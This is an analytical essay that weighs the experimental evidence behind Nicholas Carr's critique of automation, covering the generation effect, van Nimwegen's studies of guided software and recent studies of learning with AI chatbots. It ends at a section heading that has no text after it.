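# The psychological research behind Nicholas Carr's critique of automation

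## What does Carr argue, and which studies does he rely on?

Nicholas Carr is an American writer on technology and culture, known for the 2008 essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" and for *The Shallows* (2010), a book on what the internet does to our brains that was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. In *The Glass Cage* (2014), he argued that software that does our jobs for us makes us less attentive and less skilled. The title plays on "glass cockpit", the pilots' name for a flight deck where digital displays have replaced most of the dials. Carr had published the core of the argument in *The Atlantic* a year earlier. He bases much of it on experimental psychology.

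Four terms recur in that research. The generation effect is the finding that people remember an item better if they produce it themselves than if they only read it. A student who covers the back of a flashcard and comes up with the French word for "key" will tend to remember it better than one who reads both sides. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Carr's everyday example is a writer who proofreads less well because a spell-checker is running. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of checking other information, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already has, as when someone who did long division easily at school cannot manage it after twenty years with a calculator. A child who always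 had a calculator would get the same score on a test, but that is not deskilling, because the child never acquired the skill.

### The steps of the argument

*All Can Be Lost* (Carr, 2013), an essay in *The Atlantic*, begins with two plane crashes. In February 2009 a commuter flight was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot when the control yoke began to shudder, a warning that the plane was losing lift. The autopilot disconnected. The captain should have pushed the yoke forward, but he pulled it back, which raised the nose and slowed the plane. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died. That May an Air France jet flew into a storm over the Atlantic. Ice on the airspeed sensors produced false readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilot at the controls pulled back on the stick and kept pulling. All 228 people on board died.

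Carr also quotes Rory Kay, a United captain and former top safety official of the pilots' union, who told the Associated Press in 2011, "We're forgetting how to fly." He opens *The Glass Cage* with a January 2013 notice in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have their pilots do more manual flying. The FAA warned that overuse of automation could "lead to degradation of the pilot's ability to quickly recover the aircraft".

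Carr then moves from the cockpit to computer work in general. He starts from the idea that automation changes a task instead of merely taking over part of it. Scholars of automation call the opposite belief, that the rest of the task stays the same, the "substitution myth". He cites Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at George Mason University, who wrote with a colleague in 2010 that "Automation does not simply supplant human activity but rather changes it". This is an expert's summary, not the result of a particular experiment, but the flight deck illustrates it well enough. Carr says that on a typical passenger flight, a pilot holds the controls for a total of three minutes and spends much of the rest watching screens and entering data.

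The pilot has gone from actor to observer, and people are bad at observing. Carr relies here on a 1983 article in *Automatica* by Lisanne Bainbridge, an engineering psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge described designers who think human operators are unreliable and therefore leave them as little to do as possible, which in practice means watching for rare faults. Yet research going back to the radar operators of the Second World War shows that people struggle to keep their attention on an unchanging display for more than half an hour. Bainbridge added that skills deteriorate without use, so operators who are given little to do become as unreliable as the designers assumed.

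Carr also argues that observers attend too little and trust too much, problems he discusses as complacency and bias. His medical example is software that highlights suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists may give only a cursory look to the areas without highlights, and sometimes they overlook an early tumour there. Carr's definitions of both terms include trust as the cause. In complacency, people let their attention drift because they are confident in the machine, and in bias, they discount their own eyes because they trust the screen. But a person may also check too little because she is busy with something else, so evidence that people miss errors does not by itself show that excessive trust was the cause.

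Carr then moves from attention to learning, the largest leap in his essay. He introduces the generation effect, which psychologists first observed with lists of words, and writes that it has since been found to influence learning in many different circumstances. In the same paragraph he discusses Serena Williams and Magnus Carlsen, whose apparent instinct is really skill built through long repetition and struggle of the kind that software is meant to remove. His main evidence connecting the word lists to skills like theirs is an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen. Van Nimwegen gave people a logic puzzle on a computer, some with helpful software and some without, and those without help eventually did better. Carr attributes their advantage to the generation effect. Remembering words, solving puzzles and landing a plane are quite different tasks, so much of his argument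 depends on whether the effect extends to all of them.

If it does, then people who leave the work to software lose their skill or never form it. Carr titled the fourth chapter of *The Glass Cage* "The Degeneration Effect", his own reversal of the psychologists' term and not the name of an established effect in psychology. Besides the pilots, he cites in the essay the Inuit hunters of Igloolik, an island in northern Canada, and a study of accountants at three international firms. In that study, the accountants with the least helpful software showed the best understanding of business risks.

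The most vivid of these cases is that of the Inuit hunters around Igloolik, who for some 4,000 years have found their way across ice and tundra by winds, snowdrifts, stars and tides. Many of them, especially the younger ones, now use GPS. The anthropologist Claudio Aporta, who had studied the hunters for more than fifteen years, reported that their way-finding had already deteriorated. Carr also mentions a spread of serious accidents as the devices became common, but gives no figures. It is unclear how many of the hunters had forgotten how to navigate and how many had never learned. A community can lose a skill completely even if no one forgets it, because young people stop learning it.

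### Three claims that need different evidence

Throughout the essay, Carr makes three claims without separating them: people miss machines' errors, novices learn less when software helps them, and experts lose skills they once had. Any one of these could be true even if the others were false.

A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software failed to mark may still have her skill intact, and she might have found the tumour with the software off. An experimenter can show that people miss machine errors without testing learning, but has to make the machine fail at known moments and compare what its users catch with what people catch without it.

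A straightforward way to study novices is to randomly assign them to work with or without help, then test everyone without it. Van Nimwegen's puzzle study roughly followed this design. His subjects were still learning the puzzle, though, and had no long-practised skill to lose, so the result doesn't directly apply to a captain with thousands of flying hours.

Deskilling is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires measuring the same experienced people before and after they come to rely on the machine, preferably alongside colleagues who kept working by hand. Carr's evidence is weakest here. He cites the testimony of pilots and the FAA's alert, which according to his book drew on crash investigations, incident reports and cockpit studies. He also writes that as accounting software becomes more capable, "the accountants become less so", which describes a change over time. But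 the study, as he reports it, compared different firms on a single test, so the weaker accountants may have lost their knowledge of risk or may never have had it.

Even the Buffalo crash does not clearly support one claim over another. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board wrote that the captain's response "should have been automatic" and that his actions were inconsistent with his training. A pilot whose reflexes had faded might act that way, but so might one who had never properly acquired them or a competent one who was badly startled. In their New Atlantis review of the book, Evan Selinger and Jathan Sadowski quote another of the board's findings, "a significant breakdown" in how the two pilots carried out their monitoring duties, which points to inattention. The difference matters in practice because the FAA's recommendation, more flying by hand, would help pilots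 with rusty skills more than a crew that had stopped watching its instruments.

### Concessions and replies

Carr accepts that automation has many benefits. Autopilots have helped to make flying safer because they reduce fatigue, give early warning of problems and can keep a plane in the air if the crew is incapacitated. The highlights on mammograms usually help radiologists find disease. "The point is not that automation is bad," he writes in *The Glass Cage*, and he accepts that centuries of mechanisation have, by and large, greatly improved people's circumstances. His complaint about aviation is that the steady fall in crashes hides a new type of accident, in which the autopilot disconnects and the pilots cannot cope. On safety alone, his position is fairly modest, since he holds that automation prevents more deaths than it causes and could cause fewer. He was less restrained in *Automation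 Makes Us Dumb*, his 2014 essay for The Wall Street Journal, where he wrote of "worrisome evidence" that our intelligence is withering. The experiments in the Atlantic essay tested memory for words, puzzle-solving and knowledge of business risks, not general intelligence.

The most important objection Carr considers comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote about a century earlier that civilisation progresses as people become able to do a growing number of important things "without thinking about them". On this view, every chore a person hands to a tool frees the mind for something higher. Carr agrees that history offers plenty of support for this, but replies that Whitehead was writing when machines did narrow, repetitive jobs such as weaving cloth or adding figures. Software now also analyses and judges, and the person who remains may become a "high-tech clerk" who enters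 data and waits for failures.

This reply is reasonable, but it concerns what people do with the effort they save, and the studies in the essay test people only on the task that the software had made easier. An accountant who knows less about categories of risk might be spending the time she saves on harder questions about the client, or she might be doing more audits.

Carr's other answer in the book is that people choose badly when they are offered ease. He takes this from a study by the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre, who gave pagers to a hundred workers at five businesses around Chicago. The pagers beeped at seven random moments a day for a week, and at each beep the workers noted what they were doing and how they felt. They were happier and more fulfilled at work than in their free time, but at work they wished they were doing something else. Carr concludes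 that we overvalue relief from effort and are likely to waste the time that machines free up. The study helps explain why people would accept automation even if it harmed them, but it measured mood, so it cannot show that automation harms anyone's skills.

Others have proposed automating the work completely. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that if pilots make mistakes when the autopilot hands over control, humans should eventually stop flying planes. Carr answers that no machine is infallible and that complex systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee. His answer works as long as somebody has to take over in an emergency. If a machine needed no human backup, he would have to rely on his ethical argument, which no experiment on complacency could settle, that "knowing demands doing" and that the work itself makes people who they are.

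Carr also asks in the book how you measure "a subtle deterioration of skill" and answers, "You can't." But van Nimwegen's puzzle and the accountants' test were attempts to measure how much people know after working with helpful software, and without such attempts Carr would have only anecdotes. It seems better to read him as saying that businesses rarely include lost skill in their accounts, which is plausible and doesn't contradict the research.

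### From autopilots to chatbots

Carr extended the argument to generative AI in "The Myth of Automated Learning", which his list of *Articles* dates to 2025 and places in his newsletter, New Cartographies. In the opening, reprinted by the news site OODA Loop, he cites surveys from a year earlier in which nearly 90 percent of college students and more than half of high-school students were regularly using chatbots for schoolwork. Carr thinks the cheating that worried most teachers is a symptom, and that the real threat from AI is that it "discourages learning". He treats generative AI as another automation technology that, like earlier ones, replaces human labour with machine labour.

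Education differs from other work in that nobody needs the product. In the passages that the blogger Jim Nielsen excerpted from *The Myth of Automated Learning*, Carr explains that a student paper is only a proxy for the valuable work of reading, weighing evidence and forming an argument, and that the student can throw it away once the teacher has graded it. A firm that automates its audits still gets the audits it needs, but a student who automates an essay misses the work the essay was meant to prompt. This makes Whitehead's defence harder to use in a classroom, where the effort is itself the purpose.

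Students' use of chatbots is also closer to the generation effect than the cockpit was. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has at best read it, like the people in the memory experiments who only read the words. Carr is therefore now mostly making the claim about novices. He slips back towards deskilling when he writes that a B student who relies on a chatbot can hand in A work "while turning into a C student", since that student is getting worse, not just failing to improve. The surveys can't show whether students are losing skills or failing to gain them, because they record how many students use chatbots, not what the students know afterwards. Nielsen's excerpts also include striking testimony, though from only one student, who says she or he can't go ten seconds on an assignment without the chatbot, is "learning NOTHING", and feels too far behind to stop.

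Carr lists four articles for 2026, and none of their titles mentions skill or automation. One of them, "Operation Gaslight", is a review in the summer issue of The New Atlantis. It is about manipulation by the "information state", a phrase used on the journal's *Nicholas Carr* page.

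## Does producing an answer yourself make you remember it better?

People have long believed that they learn better by doing than by passively taking things in, but in the 1970s there was little solid evidence for it. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), the University of Toronto psychologists Slamecka and Graf tested the idea by comparing how well students remembered single words they had produced themselves and words they had only read.

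Both conditions had to use the same words, because people who can choose freely tend to choose words that suit them. Someone asked to pair any word with "dog" might pick the name of her own dog, which she would remember however she came across it. Some earlier researchers had let people supply their own answers, so a better score could have come from the choice of words rather than from producing them. To remove the choice, the Toronto researchers gave students in one condition a rule, a cue word and the first letter of the answer. With the rule "synonym", the cue "rapid" and the letter "f", almost everyone says "fast". Students in the other condition read both "rapid" and "fast" on the card. Everyone said both words aloud, so the amount of speaking was the same too.

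### Five experiments with word pairs

In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards with answers based on five rules: association, category, opposite, synonym and rhyme. Some students produced all the answers themselves, and the others read them. They then saw 100 sets of three words and picked the one in each set that had been an answer. The students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices. The results were the same whether students had four seconds per card or worked at their own pace.

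The producers got a median of 6 percent of the cards wrong, and the researchers left those words out of the scoring. This could have slightly inflated the producers' scores if the words they failed to produce were also harder to remember. But in the third experiment, errors were below 1 percent and the benefit remained.

In the second experiment, each of the 12 students produced some words and read others. Again they recognised more of the words they had produced, whether or not they knew that a memory test was coming. When they recognised a word, they correctly identified whether they had produced or read it 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

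The third experiment tested whether producing an answer just makes people pay more attention to the whole card. It used 24 students and 66 rhyming pairs such as "save" and "cave". Half the students took a recognition test on the answers and half on the cue words. Producing an answer improved memory for the answer but not for the cue. Students remembered the cues no better than when they had read the whole pair, even though they had needed the cue to find the answer. Slamecka and Graf cautioned that the result might differ for pairs related by meaning.

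The last two experiments tested recall, which is harder because the student has to come up with the word instead of picking it out. In Experiment 4, 12 students went through 60 cards five times, and after each round wrote down all the answers they could remember. They recalled more of the words they had produced than of the words they had read, but repetition narrowed the gap over the last two rounds. This matters for Carr's argument because he applies the effect to skills that take years of repetition.

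In Experiment 5, another 24 students saw one word of each rhyming pair and had to recall the other. Over five rounds, they recalled 68 percent of the target words they had produced and 61 percent of those they had read. They recalled 53 percent of the cue words when they had produced the target and 51 percent when they had read it. The gap was larger for the targets, but not by a statistically significant amount, so this experiment could not confirm that producing a word improves memory for that word alone.

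### Why might it happen?

Slamecka and Graf considered several explanations and did not settle on one. They ruled out extra rehearsal because the readers had as much time as the producers and could see the answer from the start. A popular theory of the time held that people remember things better when they think about their meaning than when they attend only to their sound. If that explained the benefit, it should have been weaker for rhymes, and it wasn't. The theory also doesn't easily explain the third experiment, in which the producers had to think about the cue as much as the answer and yet remembered the cue no better than the readers did.

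Two other explanations looked more promising to them. One was that producing a word forces the subject to use the relation between the two words, which a reader can ignore. The other was that producing a word may be a kind of recall, and recalling something may make it easier to remember later. In that case, they wrote, the subject "neither learns nor creates anything new" but retrieves a word he already knows. This second explanation is a problem for Carr because the student who says "fast" already knew the word, whereas a trainee accountant doesn't yet know how to judge a client's risks.

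Hirshman and Bjork later argued, in *The Generation Effect* (1988), that producing a word strengthens both the memory of the word and its link with the cue. This would explain why, in their experiments at UCLA, the benefit was larger when the test supplied the cue ("rapid: ?") than when students had to list the words without help.

### How large is the benefit?

Experiments with 12 or 24 students give only rough estimates, but many others have followed. *The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) pooled 445 results from 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. With a benefit of that size, the average person who produced the material would outscore about two thirds of those who read it. The benefit varied substantially with study design.

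In the largest review, *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020) combined 310 experiments from 126 articles and estimated that people remembered 58 percent of what they produced and 48 percent of what they read. Larger studies tended to find smaller benefits, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. When the reviewers adjusted for this, the gain fell from 10 percentage points to 8, so the effect appears to be real.

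Several of their comparisons bear on Carr's use of the effect:

| What varied | Gain from producing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Words | 13 |
| Numbers | 21 |
| Nonsense words | 0 |
| Test straight away | 10 |
| Test after more than a day | 16 |
| Easy production task | 18 |
| Difficult production task | 17 |

The longer-lasting benefit helps Carr's case, because pilots and students need to retain what they learn. The result for nonsense words is less favorable, because it suggests that people benefit mainly when the material already means something to them. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) had similarly found that producing compound nouns helped people remember familiar ones such as "cheesecake" but not unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup". This limit may not always apply, though. McCurdy and colleagues also cite experiments in which students learned new facts better when they tried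 to answer first, even if they answered wrongly, as long as someone then corrected them.

The comparison between easy and difficult tasks also fits poorly with Carr's emphasis on struggle. People gained just as much from producing easy answers as hard ones, so there is little sign here that the benefit comes from the task being hard. The reviewers did not rule out a role for effort, however, because they had to rely on each study's own definition of difficulty.

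### When the benefit shrinks or disappears

In many of these experiments, each person produces some words and reads others, which inflates the effect. Hirshman and Bjork measured how much by running two versions of nearly the same experiment. In one, each student either produced all 14 words or read them all. In the other, each student produced half the words and read the rest.

| | Read | Produced | Gain in points |
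|---|---|---|---|
| Recall without cues, one task per student | 36% | 43% | 7 |
| Recall without cues, both tasks in one list | 13% | 41% | 28 |
| Recall with cues, one task per student | 66% | 88% | 22 |
| Recall with cues, both tasks in one list | 48% | 86% | 38 |

Students remembered the words they produced about equally well in both versions, but they remembered the words they read much less well when the same list also contained words to produce. Presumably they focused on the words that required work and neglected the rest.

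Even the 7-point gain disappeared when the researchers asked students to write down only the answer, and not the cue as well. On a test without cues, students who read the words recalled 45 percent of them and those who produced them recalled 43 percent. Producing the words still helped when the test supplied the cues.

People can even remember words better after reading them than after producing them. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) explain this by distinguishing memory for the items on a list from memory for their order. Producing a word draws attention to that word and away from its place in the sequence. People often use the order to recall a list of unrelated words, so producing every word strengthens their memory for the words themselves but weakens their memory for the order. In a 1991 experiment by Nairne and colleagues, which McDaniel and Bugg review, people recalled 61 percent of the words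 from lists where they had read every word and 54 percent from lists where they had produced every word. If the words fall into obvious categories, people can use those instead of the order, and the benefit of producing usually returns.

Studies that gave each person a single task are the better guide for comparing a worker who does a whole job by hand with one who leaves it all to a program. In the 2020 review, the average gain was 7 points in those studies and 14 in studies where each person did both tasks. The mixed lists are more like one person who does some of her tasks herself and hands the others to a program. She may learn unusually little from the tasks she hands over, because her attention is elsewhere.

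### Producing an answer and recalling one

The testing effect is the finding that people remember material better after recalling it than after studying it again. It is easy to confuse with the generation effect, since both involve producing an answer instead of reading it. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010), in *Retrieval mode distinguishes the testing effect from the generation effect*, separated the two by changing only the instructions.

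Sixty students at Purdue University first saw a list of 40 words, including "love". One group then read pairs such as "heart, love". A second group saw "heart, l_v_" and filled in the first suitable word that came to mind. A third group saw the same fragment but was told to use it to recall a word from the list. The second and third groups completed 71 and 72 percent of the fragments and took about the same time. But on the final test, the third group recalled 38 percent of the words, compared with 28 percent for the second group and 27 percent for the group that had only read the pairs.

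In a second experiment, which used mixed lists, people did remember more of the items they had produced (32 percent) than of those they had read (22 percent), but they remembered 40 percent of those they had deliberately recalled. The difference between producing and recalling matters for Carr's argument because much skilled work consists of recalling things one has learned. A doctor who tries to remember the causes of a symptom before looking them up is testing herself. She may well benefit from working without help, but the testing effect would be better evidence for that than the generation effect Carr relies on.

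### From remembering words to having a skill

Carr is right that the effect is not limited to word lists. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) mention that researchers have also found it with trivia questions and mathematical problems. But his examples of expertise are the tennis player Serena Williams and the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and to apply the effect to them he needs evidence that producing answers helps people learn skills.

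The closest evidence comes from two experiments at the University of Colorado. In *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, McNamara and Healy (1998) had 64 students practise ten easy multiplication problems, such as 40 × 9, and ten hard ones, such as 14 × 9. One group worked out the answers and the other copied them from the screen. After ten rounds, the students who had worked out the answers had improved more in both speed and accuracy on the hard problems, but there was no reliable difference on the easy ones.

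The same laboratory had earlier run an unpublished study with single-digit problems. Students became faster over three one-hour practice sessions and had lost very little of that speed a month later, but it didn't matter whether they had produced the answers or copied them. McNamara and Healy think producing answers helps when it makes people develop a mental procedure they don't yet have. College students already have one for problems like 3 × 5, but not for problems like 14 × 9.

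If that is right, it supports Carr's claim about novices, who are still developing their procedures. It gives less support to his claim about experts, because an experienced captain landing a plane is more like a student doing 3 × 5. However, a few hours of copying answers can't show how years without practice would affect her. The students practised and took the test on the same 20 problems, so they may just have remembered that 14 × 9 is 126, rather than become better at multiplying.

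In the second experiment, 24 students learned 30 invented words as if they were foreign vocabulary. They all studied the list for ten minutes and then practised over two days. One group saw each English word and copied its translation, while the other tried to write the translation before seeing it. The group that tried first did better both at the end of practice and a week later. So trying to produce the answer can help people remember even nonsense words, if they see the right answer afterwards and practise repeatedly. But this group was trying to recall words they had already studied, so their advantage may come more from the testing effect.

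Some of the students who copied the words also made up memory aids linking them to the English ones. Those who did this most performed as well as the students who had produced the words. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that people who are given an answer can still learn it well if they think about it. A student who works out why a chatbot's explanation is true may therefore learn it better than one who pastes it into an essay.

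The laboratory comparison may also understate how much learning some software users lose. The readers in these experiments saw the answers and said, copied or read them. Someone whose software completes a task in the background may never see the answer, and would presumably learn less than the readers did.

None of the experiments described here tested whether people could use what they learned on something new. Students only had to recall or recognise the same words or answers they had practised. Carlsen has to find a good move in a position he has never seen before, and Williams had to return serves that were never quite the same. The evidence applies even less to physical skill, because McCurdy and colleagues left out studies in which people performed actions.

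## Does helpful software stop people from learning?

Christof van Nimwegen's experiments with helpful software are closer to Carr's subject than the word-list experiments are. Van Nimwegen and his colleagues ran several, but Carr describes only the first in his Atlantic essay.

### The puzzle and the theory

"Balls and Boxes" is a disguised version of Missionaries and Cannibals. A player has to move five blue and five yellow balls from one box to another, using a dish that holds at most three. The dish can't travel empty, and blue balls may never outnumber yellow ones in the dish or in a box, unless there are no yellow balls there. The shortest solution takes 11 trips. At one point the player has to make a move that seems to lead away from the goal, and several positions are dead ends that force a retreat. The researchers used balls to make the rules harder to learn, because people easily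 remember that cannibals eat missionaries.

Players moved the balls and the dish by clicking arrows. In the guided version, the arrows for illegal moves turned grey and did not respond, much as "Paste" is grey in Microsoft Word when there is nothing to paste. In the unguided version, every arrow always worked, but after an illegal move a message said "this is not possible", and the program undid the move once the player clicked "OK". Both groups could look up the rules at any time.

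The two programs were more alike than Carr's essay suggests when it says that one gave "step-by-step guidance" and the other "offered no assistance". The grey arrows showed which moves were legal, but not which of them led towards the solution, so guided players could still get lost. Unguided players did get some help, because the program alerted them whenever they broke a rule.

Van Nimwegen's theory draws on O'Hara and Payne's distinction between plan-based and display-based problem solving. In plan-based problem solving, people work out a route from what they remember of the task. In display-based problem solving, they react to whatever the screen shows next, which takes less memory but usually more steps. Van Nimwegen expected the grey arrows to encourage display-based problem solving. He predicted that guided players would do better at first because they didn't have to keep the rules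 in mind, but that unguided players would catch up and then overtake them because they had to learn the rules and plan.

### What happened in 2004

Thirty people aged 19 to 28 took part, 15 with each version. They tried the puzzle nine times from different starting positions, with up to seven minutes for each attempt. After the sixth attempt, they spent ten minutes on an unrelated task intended to clear the puzzle from their short-term memory. Van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf reported in *Externalization vs. Internalization* that the groups did not differ significantly in time or number of steps. The unguided players needed a few more steps at the beginning, but that difference was not significant either.

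The researchers also counted how often players ended up in dead ends, which they took as a sign of poor planning:

| Average number of dead ends | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts 1 to 3 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Attempts 4 to 6 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Attempts 7 to 9, after the break | 1.5 | 7.7 |

These averages fit the theory well, but the overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the apparent setback for guided players after the break missed it by more. Guided players also varied widely in the last three attempts, so a few people who got badly lost may account for much of the gap.

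The clearest difference came in a knowledge test at the end, where the unguided group averaged 7.3 out of 8 and the guided group 6.4. *Can more help be worse?*, a second account of the same experiment by van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, separates the questions by type. Seven showed a position and asked whether certain moves would lead to the solution, and the groups did about equally well on these (6.2 for the unguided group and 5.8 for the guided). The eighth asked for the key rule, that blue may not outnumber yellow. All 15 unguided players chose the right answer, compared with nine (60 percent) of the guided players.

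Most of the evidence for better understanding in the first session comes from one multiple-choice question. The result is still interesting because the guided players solved the puzzle just as well without being able to identify the rule behind it. The researchers compared them to people who know a safe's combination only while they are opening it.

### Eight months later

Fourteen of the 30 participants came back after eight months, seven from each group. The unguided group took an average of 432 seconds to reach their first solution, and the guided group took 778. After that first success, the two groups again did equally well.

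Carr's statement that the unguided players "finished the game almost twice as quickly" describes the averages fairly, and is more cautious than the researchers' "only half" the time. But he doesn't mention that the gap applied only to the first solution, or that the data came from 14 people. The true difference is very uncertain because the groups were small and the times within them varied widely. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the reported figures are compatible with anything from the unguided group being a minute slower to being nearly 13 minutes faster.

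The researchers called the difference significant (t(12) = 1.81, p < .05), but it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because they had predicted that the unguided group would do better. The more common two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, would have required a t of about 2.18.

The comparison also has a problem. In *Does context sensitivity in the interface help?* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2004), all 14 people used the unguided version at the second session, this time without access to the rules. Half of them already knew that version. The others had never used one that let them make illegal moves, so part of their delay may have come from the unfamiliar program. This is not entirely a flaw for Carr's purposes, since he is concerned with what happens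 when the help disappears, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the puzzle each group had forgotten.

A later result from the same session supports Carr's argument better, but he leaves it out of the essay. The 14 people first solved a puzzle about wolves and sheep with the same rules and solution as Balls and Boxes, and the two groups did equally well. They then had eight minutes with a version of Missionaries and Cannibals that had three of each character instead of five and ran in the opposite direction. Those who had earlier played without guidance solved it 4.1 times on average, and the others 1.4 times, a difference that would be statistically significant even in a two-tailed test. The research on word lists lacks this kind of evidence because it tested people only on what they had practised. But each group had only seven people, and the groups had shown no difference on the wolves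 and sheep puzzle a few minutes earlier, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The researchers described the work as a pilot study. Van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf suggested in *The Over-Assisting Interface*, another paper on the same 30 people, that the puzzle had been too easy to reveal differences in performance, because everyone did very well after three or four attempts.

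### Did Carr misreport the experiment?

Carr writes that people using the helpful software "made quicker progress at the outset". The 2004 papers don't support this. The researchers had predicted that this group would have an early advantage, but reported that they had hardly found one. A year later, they wrote that the helpful software had given no advantage at any point.

However, Carr seems to have worked from van Nimwegen's 2008 dissertation, *The paradox of the guided user*, whose conclusions include the phrase he quotes, "imprinting of knowledge". Usability Post's *The Dark Side Of Usability* (2011), a blogger's summary of the dissertation, says that unguided players were slower at the puzzle at first but quickly caught up. Carr may therefore have reported his source correctly, although the blogger doesn't say whether the early difference was significant. Carr dates the start of the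 research to 2005, a year after the first papers came out.

Carr attributes the result to the generation effect, but the 2004 papers never mention that effect and attribute the result to planning. The two ideas are related because both involve people working something out for themselves, but completing "rapid, f" with a word the student already knows is different from planning how to solve a puzzle.

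Error messages might also have caused the difference. The researchers worried that the messages had held the unguided players back, because clicking them away took time. But O'Hara and Payne had found that people plan more when mistakes slow them down, so the delays could have helped the unguided players learn. If so, people might have learned just as much from a guided program that was equally slow.

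In the next experiment, reported in *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving* (2005), van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf removed the messages, so nothing happened when an unguided player tried an illegal move. They also gave the 32 students no rules and told them to find out for themselves how the puzzle worked. The groups again took equally long and solved equally many puzzles, and the unguided players again knew more of the crucial rules afterwards, averaging 1.95 out of 3 compared with 1.0 for the guided players. Delays from the messages can't explain that difference, though even a click that does nothing wastes a little time.

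The researchers had also told half of each group to work as fast as possible and the other half to think hard and plan. Among unguided players, those told to hurry tried about 164 illegal moves on average in the first set of puzzles, and those told to plan tried about 82. Guided players made about the same number of unnecessary moves whichever instruction they had received. The researchers concluded that the grey arrows had absorbed these players' attention so fully that they ignored or forgot the advice to plan. If that is right, telling people to think for themselves may do little good while the software is offering them the next move.

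### From coloured balls to a conference schedule

The 2005 puzzle paper warned that results from such an artificial task could not be expected to carry over to realistic ones. *Performance in a planning task* (Van Nimwegen and Burgos, 2005) used a task closer to office work, in which 43 current or former students in higher education scheduled speakers for a conference. Each speaker needed one or two hours, a room big enough for the expected audience and, in some cases, a projector. In the guided version, clicking on a speaker turned all the suitable free slots green. In the unguided version, users had to check the requirements themselves. A suitable slot could still be a bad choice, because another speaker might need it later.

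| Average over five schedules | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds before the first move | 19.8 | 15.3 |
| Seconds between moves | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Unnecessary moves | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Moves abandoned halfway | 0.5 | 2.1 |

All these differences were significant. The unguided users thought for longer and made fewer wasted moves, and they took about the same total time. The researchers had asked people beforehand, in a questionnaire, whether they enjoyed hard thinking, and their answers made no difference to the results.

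This experiment supports the theory about planning better than the puzzle does, but it measured how people worked while using the software, not what they learned from it. Usability Post describes a later task that is more relevant to learning. People who had used the conference planner moved on to scheduling ferries, with a program that looked different but posed the same underlying problem. Those who had worked without hints were faster from the start and made far fewer unnecessary moves.

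Van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp (2009), in *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations*, had people switch between guided and unguided versions of an interface partway through. Those who moved from the unguided to the guided version worked as efficiently as before, while switching the other way affected efficiency. On a new task, people who had started with guidance and then lost it did worst. This suggests that the order matters, and that people might safely use a helpful program once they have learned to do the task without it.

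These studies also conflict with one of Carr's general claims. "Learning requires inefficiency," Carr writes, and he thinks businesses will rarely accept the loss of speed. But in van Nimwegen's experiments, guided users finished no sooner than unguided ones. The case against these particular hints is therefore stronger than Carr's, because users learned less and gained little in return. The hints are also a poor model for software that saves hours of work, where a user might reasonably decide to learn less.

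### The accountants

Carr's evidence that the same thing happens at work comes from the Australian study of three international accounting firms. At two of them, accountants answered basic questions about a client and the software recommended risks to include in the audit file. At the third, the software displayed a list of possible risks and the accountants had to pick the relevant ones. The third firm's accountants did better when tested on risks in industries they had audited, and this was also true among people who had spent more than five years at their firm.

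The researchers did not assign the software to the firms, and only one firm had the simpler kind. Any other difference between that firm and the rest, such as better training, stricter recruitment or a different mix of clients, could have produced the same result. A firm that expects its staff to know about risks might also buy software that requires them to choose.

Even if the software was responsible, the generation effect may not be the reason. The accountants at the third firm read through a list of risks and did not have to think of them themselves. They probably saw many risks that the other firms' software never showed its users, and they may have known more just because they had read more.

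### Learning with AI assistants

Newer experiments test chatbots that can do the whole task. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutoring version instructed to give hints based on teachers' advice without giving away the answer. A third group had only their usual course materials. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

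In practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the group without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, however, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

This experiment is much stronger evidence for Carr's claim about novices than the puzzle experiment. It was far larger, the students were learning real school material, and the help clearly improved their work while they had it. It also shows that the harm depends on the software's design, which fits Carr's concession in his essay that the best instructional programs demand hard work and reinforce skills through repetition. But the tutor only avoided the harm. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice as classmates who worked without it, but scored no higher in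 the exam.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, that half averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. The assistant also didn't make people significantly faster on average, a result much like van Nimwegen's.

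The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which the researchers think helped them learn. Among those with AI, people who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write everything. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. Still, the result fits the earlier vocabulary experiment, where students who made up memory aids did well despite copying.

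### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

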